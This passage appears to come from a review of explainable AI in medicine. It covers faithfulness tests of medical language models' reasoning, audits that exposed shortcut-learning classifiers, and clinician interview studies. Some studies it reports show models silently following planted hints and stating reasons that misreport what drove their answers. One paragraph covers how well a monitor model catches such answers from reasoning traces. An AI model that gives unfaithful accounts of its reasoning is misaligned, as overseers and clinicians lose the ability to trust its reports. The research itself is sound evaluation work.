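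A different edit gave nearly the opposite result. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested two small models that answer questions about medical images, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on 1,000 questions each. On closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions, they changed one clinical detail in the model's reasoning so that it implied a different answer, for example from "the heart appears enlarged" to "the heart appears normal". They then had the model continue as though it had written the edited text.

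LLaVA-Med's answer followed the edit in 73.5% of eligible cases, and MedGemma's in 61.6%. Rewording the text without changing its meaning changed at most 3.3% of answers. When Bhowal and colleagues instead presented the edited text as outside evidence, the rates fell to 33.3% and 55.9%, so a low score can result from how researchers present the edit. Edits that swapped left and right had much less effect, with rates of 17.2% and 47.4% even under the stronger test.

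These rates show that the answer depends on the text, but the test is easy to pass when the text nearly states the answer. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 10.7 words, and a sentence like "the heart appears normal" already answers the question of whether the heart is enlarged. The test also does not show why the model wrote the original statement. A hospital's watermark might lead a model to write that the heart is enlarged, and its answer would still follow from that sentence.

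A hint can also affect a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it, so searching the reasoning for the hint can miss its effect. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 reasoning traces in which the 14B version of DeepSeek-R1 had adopted a planted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each trace at several points, gave the model the part before the cut along with the same question, minus the hint, and let it finish 30 times. When the hint was a false clinical claim, half of the completions gave the planted answer once the model had about a third of the trace, compared with about 70% for a bare assertion.

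### Changing a clinical fact

The third kind of test changes the patient's case and compares the effect on the answer with the stated reasons. If removing a fact changes the answer, the explanation should have cited that fact. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured the effect of removing fact *j* as

$$D_j = \sum_y P_{-j}(y)\,\ln\frac{P_{-j}(y)}{P(y)}$$

where *P*(*y*) is the share of repeated answers that choose option *y* for the full case, and *P*₋ⱼ(*y*) is the share after the removal. If the answers shift from 80% A and 20% B to an even split, the effect is 0.22. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects of the facts and how often the explanations cite them.

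On 30 MedQA questions, the score was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 1 would be a perfect match. The sample was too small to rank the models. One question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, said she was fat and refused food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, at 0.32, but none of Claude's explanations cited it. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of only 0.07 and 0.10.

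Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to name the key clinical concepts in each of 150 MedQA questions, then removed the concepts one at a time. Removing a concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. The answer changed less often when the original was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). They take this as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

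These results could have more ordinary explanations. Several findings often support a correct diagnosis, so it should survive the loss of one. Some answers also change by chance when a researcher repeats the question. One of the models, OpenBioLLM, gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs on unchanged questions, so chance could account for most of its 28% rate of change. Bolla and colleagues also found that models with less consistent answers to a question tended to score as more faithful on it, as we would expect if the changes were due to chance.

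Citing a source does not guarantee faithfulness either. Afolabi and colleagues required every reasoning step to include an exact quotation from the case, then blacked out the quoted words and asked the model again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. The quotations let a doctor confirm that a finding was in the case, but the model could usually reach the same answer without the quoted words.

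Xu and colleagues changed details in the case instead of deleting them, for example by turning "reports fever" into "does not report fever". In 72.9% of cases, the model's reasoning did not mention the change and its answer stayed the same. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them, so most of the unchanged answers are not errors.

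Whether the unchanged reasoning is a fault depends on the definition of faithfulness. Xu and colleagues expect faithful reasoning to reflect any meaningful clinical change. Matton and colleagues' measure still counts an explanation as faithful if it omits a fact that had no effect on the answer. The failure is clearer when the text contradicts the new case. When the question changed from acute to chronic mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug.

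A model can also be asked to predict what would change its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision would change, then checked whether it did. Larger models succeeded more often. Prompting the models with a rationale made their explanations more plausible but less faithful, because the edits were smaller and closer to human reasoning but changed the decision less often.

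### How current the tested models are

Most of these models were old by December 2026. Matton and colleagues used models from mid-2024 or earlier, and Afolabi and colleagues used leading models from 2025. The newest model in any of the medical studies was GPT-5.4, from March 2026. None of the studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

Some weaknesses disappear in newer models. Barez and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which biasing the order of answer options cut older models' accuracy by up to 36%, though the models' explanations never mentioned the order. Afolabi and colleagues tried a similar bias on their three models and found almost no effect, although the same models readily followed explicit hints. The exact rates for older models are therefore a poor guide to newer ones, and a hospital would need to repeat the tests on the model it plans to use.

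### When a checkable argument is enough

A doctor could reply that a good argument is useful wherever it came from. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justifies it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful, but it can still help a doctor check the diagnosis. Mathematicians likewise accept a proof without knowing how its author thought of it.

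This reply is convincing when the doctor can check everything the conclusion depends on, as with a drug interaction or a dose calculated from weight and kidney function. A reliable citation is then more useful than a faithful account of how the model reached its conclusion. The reply is weaker for a difficult diagnosis, because an argument can contain only true sentences and still omit evidence against the diagnosis. To notice the omission, the doctor would have to review the whole case, and experiments would have to test whether doctors do so.

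Someone who needs to know how the model will behave with other patients needs more than an argument they can check. A developer looking for a shortcut and a regulator asking whether a patient's sex affected the answer both need to know what the model based its answer on. Neither should rely on the stated reasons for this. They can instead change the patient's sex in a large sample of cases and compare the answers.

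The same applies to a doctor who wants to know what would change a recommendation. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes a hypothetical clinic that asks a chatbot whether to send a patient with chest pain for a same-day heart review. When staff change the result for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, from "pending" to "elevated", the recommendation and the reasons both change. But the staff cannot tell how much weight the result had, though they could with a simple scoring rule.

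Automatic monitoring can work even if the text is not fully faithful, as long as it contains enough clues that something has gone wrong. Linzmayer and Elhadad used a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, to look for answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught 78% of the misled answers when given gpt-oss-120b's reasoning trace, but at most 32% when given any model's response. The 78% is probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the monitor's instructions after studying the same data. A hospital that uses GPT-5.4 could not monitor its reasoning trace this way, because OpenAI does not release the full trace.

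## Audits in which explanations exposed, or missed, a faulty model

An explanation method that often fails in tests can still be useful if it sometimes helps a developer find a serious fault in a model. The best evidence that this happens comes from audits in which researchers noticed something odd in an explanation of a particular model and then checked it by other means.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

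The best-known case began in the mid-1990s, when a project involving several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that a less accurate method, which produces readable rules, learned the strange rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

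According to a later talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors told the researchers that the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that was keeping them alive.

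To catch this fault, someone had to read the rule and know how hospitals treat asthma. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals could not have caught it, because those patients had received the same care and the rule was accurate for them. Checking for the statistical association property would not have caught it either, since asthma was associated with survival in the data.

The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They also knew ways to remove the pattern from a neural network, but they worried that the network might have learned other dangerous patterns, for example about pregnant women, that they had no way of seeing.

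Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to records of 14,199 patients from the project and trained a generalized additive model that also included interactions between a few pairs of inputs. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest (0.857 against 0.846), and the asthma pattern reappeared. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, and proposed editing the model if further investigation confirmed this.

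This case supports interpretable models more than post-hoc explanations. The researchers never explained the neural networks. They inferred that the networks had learned the asthma pattern because a simpler method had found it in the same data.

### COVID-19 classifiers that relied on hospital markings

An audit of networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays made more use of post-hoc explanations. In 2020, several teams reported high accuracy for such networks. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to see what they relied on. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific articles and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources also separated positive from negative images.

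When DeGrave and colleagues tested the networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Heatmaps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, arrows drawn on the X-ray, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the two sources. The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. It changed the lungs as a radiologist would expect, but often also added or removed the letters.

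To test whether the letters affected the diagnosis, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. Swapping in letters that were more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. The effect was significantly larger than that of swapping random patches of the same size. This experiment is much stronger evidence than the heatmaps, which only helped identify what to swap.

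The drop in performance on the Spanish data had already shown that something was wrong, without the help of an explanation method. DeGrave and colleagues argue that external testing is not enough, because a shortcut may also work at the new hospital. For example, their networks used the patient's position in the image, which differed between positive and negative patients in the Spanish data too, so some of the remaining performance probably came from this shortcut. But the researchers also had good reason to suspect a shortcut before they made any heatmaps, because they knew how other teams had assembled the data.

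Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data without explaining a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one image property, such as sharpness. If the sharpness detector can tell positive images from negative ones, a diagnostic model could use sharpness as a shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection of X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A heatmap would be a poor way to find such a difference, because sharpness isn't confined to one part of an image.

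### Skin-lesion classifiers and generated images

Colour and texture are also hard to show on a heatmap, and they matter a great deal in photographs of skin. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) therefore used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. For each classifier, they trained a generative model to produce two realistic versions of a photograph, one that the classifier rated benign and one it rated malignant. They designed the training so that the two versions would differ only in ways that affected the rating.

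Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these pairs in random order, without knowing which version the classifier had labeled malignant, and listed the differences. The most common difference was in the darkness of the lesion, which dermatologists also use in diagnosis. But the pairs also differed outside the lesion, in hair, skin texture, brown spots and an overall pink tint. Some of these features made a malignant prediction more likely in some classifiers and less likely in others.

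DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the effect of the tint by shifting the colours of 20,260 images. A classifier called DeepDerm gave pinker images malignancy scores up to 0.17 lower, while Scanoma, one of the apps, gave them higher scores. Both results matched what the dermatologists had seen in the generated pairs. A change of lighting or camera settings could therefore alter a diagnosis. The researchers could not reliably edit most other features separately, so the evidence for hair and skin texture comes from the generated images.

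Not everything on the dermatologists' list is a fault. Brown spots on the surrounding skin can indicate sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, although no established guideline uses them for diagnosis. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that such audits would let developers correct wrong associations like the one with hair, but the audit did not test whether a corrected classifier would diagnose more accurately.

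### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

These cases show that explanations can help expose a faulty model, but not how often they do. A team that finds nothing unusual in its heatmaps has little to publish and may never learn whether they missed a fault. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues note that attempts to apply explainable AI to medical images often miss severe faults. Estimating a success rate requires testing explanations on models in which researchers have planted faults.

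In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class only. For hand X-rays, which the network used to estimate bone maturity, the tag appeared only on images of children before puberty. To test a network, they added the cue to images it had put in other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of those images moved into the cue's class, and sound if fewer than 10% did for every combination of cue and class.

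When the tag was present, all four attribution methods highlighted it. On hand X-rays, their maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marks only the tag. Unrelated images score close to zero on this measure. But the methods also highlighted the tag when the network was sound and did not use the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore cannot conclude that the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed when a network relied on the blurred background.

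Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps for images without the tag, which a developer unaware of the tag might use. On hand X-rays, maps from the faulty and sound networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, so the fault did change the maps. This is little help in practice, because a developer normally has no sound copy of the network to compare against, and a map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of scoring explanations and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

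Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and others saw the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, affects the output. A control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned some participants in each group about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

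| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation doubted the faulty model more than the control group did, but they did not reject it. Only those who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. The participants were judging dogs, so a radiologist might do better with X-rays, but would also have to notice cues that have nothing to do with radiology.

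The pneumonia case shows that an explanation can expose a fault nobody suspected. The explanation was a written rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death, which would have surprised any doctor who read it. A heatmap is less likely to reveal such a fault because it only marks an area of an image.

Some cues are also invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. An earlier study by the same researchers compared heatmaps for Alzheimer's disease on MRI with heatmaps for sex and race, and found that networks detecting the disease used sex and race as shortcuts. Auditors can use this method without seeing the cue, but they still have to think of sex or race as a possible shortcut.

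Software can also suggest possible spurious cues. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a method that looks for images whose explanations, or whose activity inside the network, differ from the rest. The method then models what those images have in common to find more of them. The paper applies it to four medical tasks and publishes labels for the spurious cues it found. However, a cue that appears in most images of a disease might not stand out in this way.

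### Looking for features inside the network

Since 2025, several teams have tried to produce explanations that name what a network has detected. Many medical systems now build on a foundation model, a large network trained on a huge collection of images, which turns each new image into a list of numbers. A smaller model then makes the diagnosis from that list. The numbers are hard to interpret because each one usually mixes several visual patterns.

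A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will then correspond to one recognisable pattern. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) calculate the features *h* from the original list *z*, and a reconstruction *ẑ* from the features, as

$$h = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_e(z - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{z} = W_d h + b_d$$

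where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the offsets *b* to minimise

$$\|\hat{z} - z\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Witte and colleagues turned 768 numbers into 3,840 features. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the images in which it is strongest. They can also set it to zero and see whether the diagnosis changes, which tests its effect directly, as swapping the letters did for the COVID-19 networks.

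In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) used this method to audit a network that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. Switching off the five most important features changed the result from "tumour" to "normal" in more than 80% of 1,000 images. The most important feature corresponded to sheets of large cancer cells, and the next to cancer cells mixed with immune cells. This suggests that the network relies on signs that pathologists also use.

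A readable feature may account for only part of a diagnosis. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, matched 69 of 2,048 features to tissue patterns that pathologists had outlined in prostate samples. Removing the named features for a cancer pattern eliminated 49% to 98% of the system's predictions of that pattern, more than removing any of 20 comparable random sets. At the lower end, unnamed features were enough to sustain about half of the predictions. Zafeiriou and colleagues also cite evidence that retraining a sparse autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features, so an auditor might find a suspicious feature in one run and not in the next.

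The method could help auditors find cues they don't already suspect, because it produces a list of candidates to inspect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies it to pneumothorax, where a model can use chest drains as a shortcut. From 12,288 features, the researchers kept the 120 that best separated patients with and without the condition. They then had a language model score how spurious each feature was, without giving it any labels for drains. In one version they asked it about tubes and drains, and in the other they asked only whether the feature marked something that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax. The second version did not require the auditor to suspect drains.

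Finding an unwanted feature does not always make the model easy to fix. Witte and colleagues identified features that revealed which scanner had produced a tissue image, and removed them before training a model to predict whether prostate cancer would return. Removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features raised the average area under the curve only from 0.614 to 0.622 on four kinds of images absent from the training data. For unusually thin tissue sections, the area under the curve fell from 0.605 to 0.586.

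### Explanation as a tool for discovery

An odd feature may also be a medical sign that nobody has recognised. Kim and colleagues examined a model that uses ordinary microscope slides to predict whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which helps determine treatment. Two of the model's most important features corresponded to "hobnail" cells, which bulge into the spaces inside glands. Kim and colleagues describe these cells as a previously unrecognised marker of the mutation.

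The evidence for this marker is still weak. Among 530 patients, the two features had correlations of 0.19 and 0.33 with the mutation, so they account for only about 4% and 11% of the variation. The patients also came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which Kim and colleagues had used to train the sparse autoencoder. To confirm the marker, pathologists would need to look for hobnail cells in patients from outside that collection.

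In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested whether their discovery method could rediscover what pathologists already know, comparing its results with pathologists' written descriptions for seven tasks. The method explains a slide using a few entries from a fixed list of named tissue patterns, and it recovered much of what the pathologists had described. A version that scored every pattern on the list did no better than a random baseline. This is encouraging for the sparse method, although Lazard and colleagues present its results as hypotheses for experts to check.

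*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined two models of gene activity in single cells. Between 29% and 59% of their features matched entries in databases of known biology. But in a test of whether the features also captured which genes control others, only 5 of 48 regulatory genes passed, even with data from several tissues. The models had mostly learned which genes are active together, and association cannot establish a cause, as the mathematics of attribution also shows.

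Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes an audit of Pleiades, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. The audit produced the closest thing to a discovery that independent data have confirmed. Goodfire, which develops tools for studying the inside of AI models, expected Pleiades to rely on chemical marks on the DNA. Instead, nine features, all strongly correlated with fragment length, accounted for most of its performance.

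Goodfire then built a simple logistic regression from 11 measurements of fragment length, using data from 81 people in Oxford. On 25 people from a separate group, it reached an area under the curve of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95), compared with 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79) for a similar model based on the chemical marks. This result supports a link between fragment length and Alzheimer's, but with so few people, the intervals are too wide to establish that length is the better marker.

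Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how researchers collected the samples rather than the disease. The COVID-19 networks had the same kind of problem, and testing a second group of patients would not reveal it if collection differed in the same way there. Goodfire reports that tests in larger groups are under way.

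## Interviews and surveys on what users want explained

Developers and regulators can spend weeks auditing one model. A doctor or nurse who receives an alert has far less time and may want different information. Researchers have tried to find out what clinicians want to know, mostly by interviewing them.

In an early study, *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care clinicians imagined an alarm warning of an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected. The emergency clinicians imagined that a triage model had ranked a healthy-looking patient as high risk.

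Clinicians in both departments wanted to know which of the patient's measurements had driven the prediction, so they could compare it with their own judgment. They also wanted to know how certain the prediction was. Some suggested that the model should alert them only when certainty was very high, because they already had too many alarms. They would accept an imperfect model if they knew its limitations, such as not using part of the patient's history.

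The clinicians thought that seeing similar past patients could help with a difficult diagnosis but would not be useful in an emergency. Some also wanted to know what treatment those patients had received and how it had turned out. These are medical questions that an explanation of the model would not answer.

### Reactions to conflicting explanations

Different explanation methods can rank the same patient's measurements differently. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units how they would respond to such differences. The study concerned a model that predicts up to eight hours ahead whether a patient's vital signs will trigger the hospital's early-warning system.

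For each of two patients, the participants saw the three inputs that each of two methods ranked most important. For the first patient, one method put the vital sign that triggered the alarm at the top, while the other left it out. For the second patient, both methods included the vital sign but ranked it differently.

Most participants were not troubled by the conflict. Twelve of the 14 said that an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and that they would weigh it alongside everything else they knew. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alarm seriously even if the explanation was poor, because the staff would look for the cause themselves.

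This attitude is reasonable when the explanation only prompts someone to check on the patient. It would be riskier for the neurologist in Siegel and colleagues' multiple sclerosis example, who has no quick examination to show which heatmap is right. Rahman and colleagues also chose two patients for whom the model's prediction was correct, so the interviews do not show how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations of a false alarm.

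The participants tended to favour whichever explanation matched their own thinking. Twelve linked such agreement to trust, and a senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because it fitted "my ground truth". But agreement shows only that an explanation is plausible, and an unfaithful explanation could easily be plausible too. A junior doctor warned that AI output can become a bargaining chip when clinical teams disagree about a patient. If two explanations conflicted, each team could cite the one that supported its view.

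### Differences between tasks and professions

A nurse in the Australian study saw less need for a complex explanation when a system assigns a bed than when it diagnoses pneumonia that could be mistaken for chronic lung disease. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026) interviewed six healthcare professionals and surveyed 41, mostly in Navarra, Spain, who similarly trusted AI more with administrative work than with clinical decisions.

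The Australian and Spanish participants differed in how much explanation they wanted. Seven of the Australian participants asked for explanations that were simple, concise and optional. According to Cadena-Yanez and colleagues, the Spanish respondents wanted explanations in every clinical context, and cared more about medical evidence and agreement with clinical protocols than about simplicity. The Spanish sample included dentists, dermatologists and general practitioners, who may have more time to read than intensive-care staff. The researchers also recruited by email, which may have attracted people interested in AI.

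Doctors often want to know why a diagnosis is not some other disease. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), doctors wrote their own explanations of diagnoses and frequently ruled out alternatives as well as listing symptoms. A SHAP chart for pneumonia does not rule out other diseases, because it only divides the pneumonia score among the input features. Pathologists may also want to know about the model as a whole. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) cites a 2019 study by Cai and colleagues in which pathologists using AI to diagnose prostate cancer asked how conservative its decisions were and what data its developers had trained it on.

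Developers may not anticipate what clinicians want explained. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on an output in their normal work, and some learned what a system could do by experimenting with it.

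Nurses and physicians also seem to use explanations differently. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centres. After seeing explanations of a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care, physicians rated explanations as more important than they had before, but nurses did not. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow set protocols more often, so an explanation is less likely to change what they do. The paper cites earlier work by Barda and colleagues in which physicians wanted insight into the patient's condition, while nurses wanted information they could act on directly.

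Participants in Brown and colleagues' survey each saw five high-risk cases with three kinds of explanation: attributions from integrated gradients, counterfactuals, and rules listing conditions sufficient for the prediction. They rated statements about each explanation from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They also ranked the five measurements that best indicated the patient's risk, and could change the ranking after each explanation. The table shows the averages.

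| Explanation | Increased trust in the model | Increased understanding of the model | Was understandable | Changes to the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Rule | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Attribution came first on every measure, and Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritise it, but the case for this is weaker than it looks. The differences are small, and those in trust and understanding were no longer significant when participants rated each kind of explanation in general at the end. The attributions also showed 5.6 inputs on average, compared with 3.8 for each of the other two kinds of explanation, so they gave participants more reasons to change a ranking.

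The participants may also have been wrong to think they understood the model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that integrated gradients cannot reliably show whether raising an input would raise the risk. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes another likely misreading, in which a practitioner sees low blood pressure listed as the main factor in a sepsis alert and assumes that sepsis caused it. Clinicians may like attributions partly because it is easy to build a medical explanation from them.

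Time pressure alone doesn't always predict which explanation users will prefer. In a thesis comparing explanation tools, Orlowska found that infectious-disease clinicians preferred SHAP, while emergency clinicians liked both SHAP and Araucana, which took more mental effort to use.

### Choosing a treatment for sepsis

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) began *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* by observing six intensive-care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals of one American hospital system. A team typically saw five to ten patients in two hours, or 12 to 24 minutes per patient, including reports and discussion. Treatment habits varied greatly between units, and clinicians most wanted help with complicated patients.

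Sivaraman and colleagues asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while choosing treatments for four sepsis patients from past records. One patient, a woman in her fifties, was producing no urine, and her low blood pressure could have come from sepsis, liver failure or both. The physicians had to decide whether to give fluids, which can build up in the lungs, or drugs that raise blood pressure but can disturb the heart's rhythm.

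Each physician had AI support for three of the four patients. The system compared each patient with the 100 most similar cases in past records. Depending on the version, it showed what was unusual about the patient, how often doctors had chosen a particular treatment in similar cases, how risk differed between treatments, or which treatment it recommended.

Some information helped physicians resolve a contradiction in the case, while other information led them to consider an alternative or favour a plan. They valued information that was relevant to the part of the decision they were working on and added to what they already knew. It is hard to choose one best explanation even for a single task, because physicians' questions change as they work through the decision.

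Some of the Toronto clinicians wanted to know what happened to similar patients but did not want to look through old cases in an emergency. A count of the treatments those patients received is much quicker to read. Because this count does not explain a prediction, a developer who started with an explanation algorithm might never think of offering it.

### Physicians' legal worries

Doctors also worry about who will be blamed if an AI system contributes to a mistake. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians, most of them in training, about choosing a drug dose with an imaginary AI system. They asked what mistakes the computer and its users might make, but didn't mention the law, to avoid prompting legal concerns.

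The physicians expected the system to miss things that a medical record captures poorly, such as the physical examination and the patient's social situation. They also worried about typing errors in the record, outdated guidelines and patients unlike those in the training data. And they thought they or their colleagues might simply accept the AI's answer in a busy hospital.

Feature attribution can help with only some of these problems. It may reveal that a dose depends on a mistyped patient weight, but it cannot assign importance to an examination finding that the model never received. A list of information the system lacks would be more useful in the second case, and the Toronto clinicians asked for something similar.

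The physicians still regarded their own judgment as the best protection for patients and for themselves. They were less sure how to document their decisions when using AI, or how to report its errors. Mansi and Riedl recommend that systems provide information relevant to these decisions, including how medical notes and audit requests might become part of a legal case.

Physicians' beliefs about their liability may affect how they respond to AI advice, whatever the law requires. Mansi and Riedl cite evidence that doctors often misjudge their legal risk but still order extra tests to reduce it. A doctor who expects blame for overriding the AI may follow it against their better judgment, while one who expects blame either way may ignore it. A more faithful explanation of the dose would not address either concern. The Dutch clinicians in Mingels and Penders' reanalysis largely left accountability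 to their institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors.

### What patients want

Researchers have rarely asked patients these questions. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a study that compared physicians with people standing in for patients in diagnostic scenarios. Both groups valued causal explanations and mechanistic ones, which describe how a cause produces its effect. The patient stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than the physicians were.

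The preference for counterfactual explanations is understandable, since people who are ill often want to know what could have been different. But patients may mistake a counterfactual for medical advice. The people in the study were also not facing their own diagnosis.

Many patients may care more about having a doctor in charge than about any particular explanation. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 American adults, in which 56% were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could overrule it, but only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. In a separate survey of 1,007 clinicians, only 36% of doctors thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could overrule, so doctors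 may be poor judges of what their patients want.

Patients may struggle with an explanation that a doctor finds clear. Ankolekar (2026) notes that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty with health information. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ voice* were generally positive about AI tools but worried about how the tools would affect their relationship with patients.

### Tasks and needs compared

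The table combines these findings, with questions reworded from the scenarios and the participants' answers. "No study" means none of the studies above provides evidence for that cell.

| Task | User | Time available | Question asked | Explanation wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Emergency clinicians | Short | Why does a patient who looks well have a high-risk score? | The patient's most important inputs and the model's certainty | Tonekaboni and colleagues |
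| Diagnosis | Doctors | No study | Why this disease and not another? | Supporting symptoms and reasons to exclude alternatives | *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* |
| Diagnosis | Pathologists | No study | How cautious is the model, and what data trained it? | A description of the whole model | Cai and colleagues, cited in *Clinicians’ Voice* |
| Diagnosis | People standing in for patients | No study | What caused this, and what would have changed the result? | Causal, mechanistic and counterfactual | *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* |
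| Treatment choice, sepsis | Intensive-care physicians | About 12–24 minutes on rounds | Which of several reasonable plans suits this patient? | Varies with the stage of the decision | Sivaraman and colleagues |
| Treatment choice, drug dose | Hospital physicians | No study | What might the system have missed, and who is responsible? | Context about data, guidelines and documentation | Mansi and Riedl |
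| Monitoring | Intensive-care doctors and nurses | Minutes for cardiac arrest, up to eight hours for deterioration | Does this patient need attention, and for what? | Brief trends in vital signs, with the model's certainty | Tonekaboni and colleagues; Rahman and colleagues |
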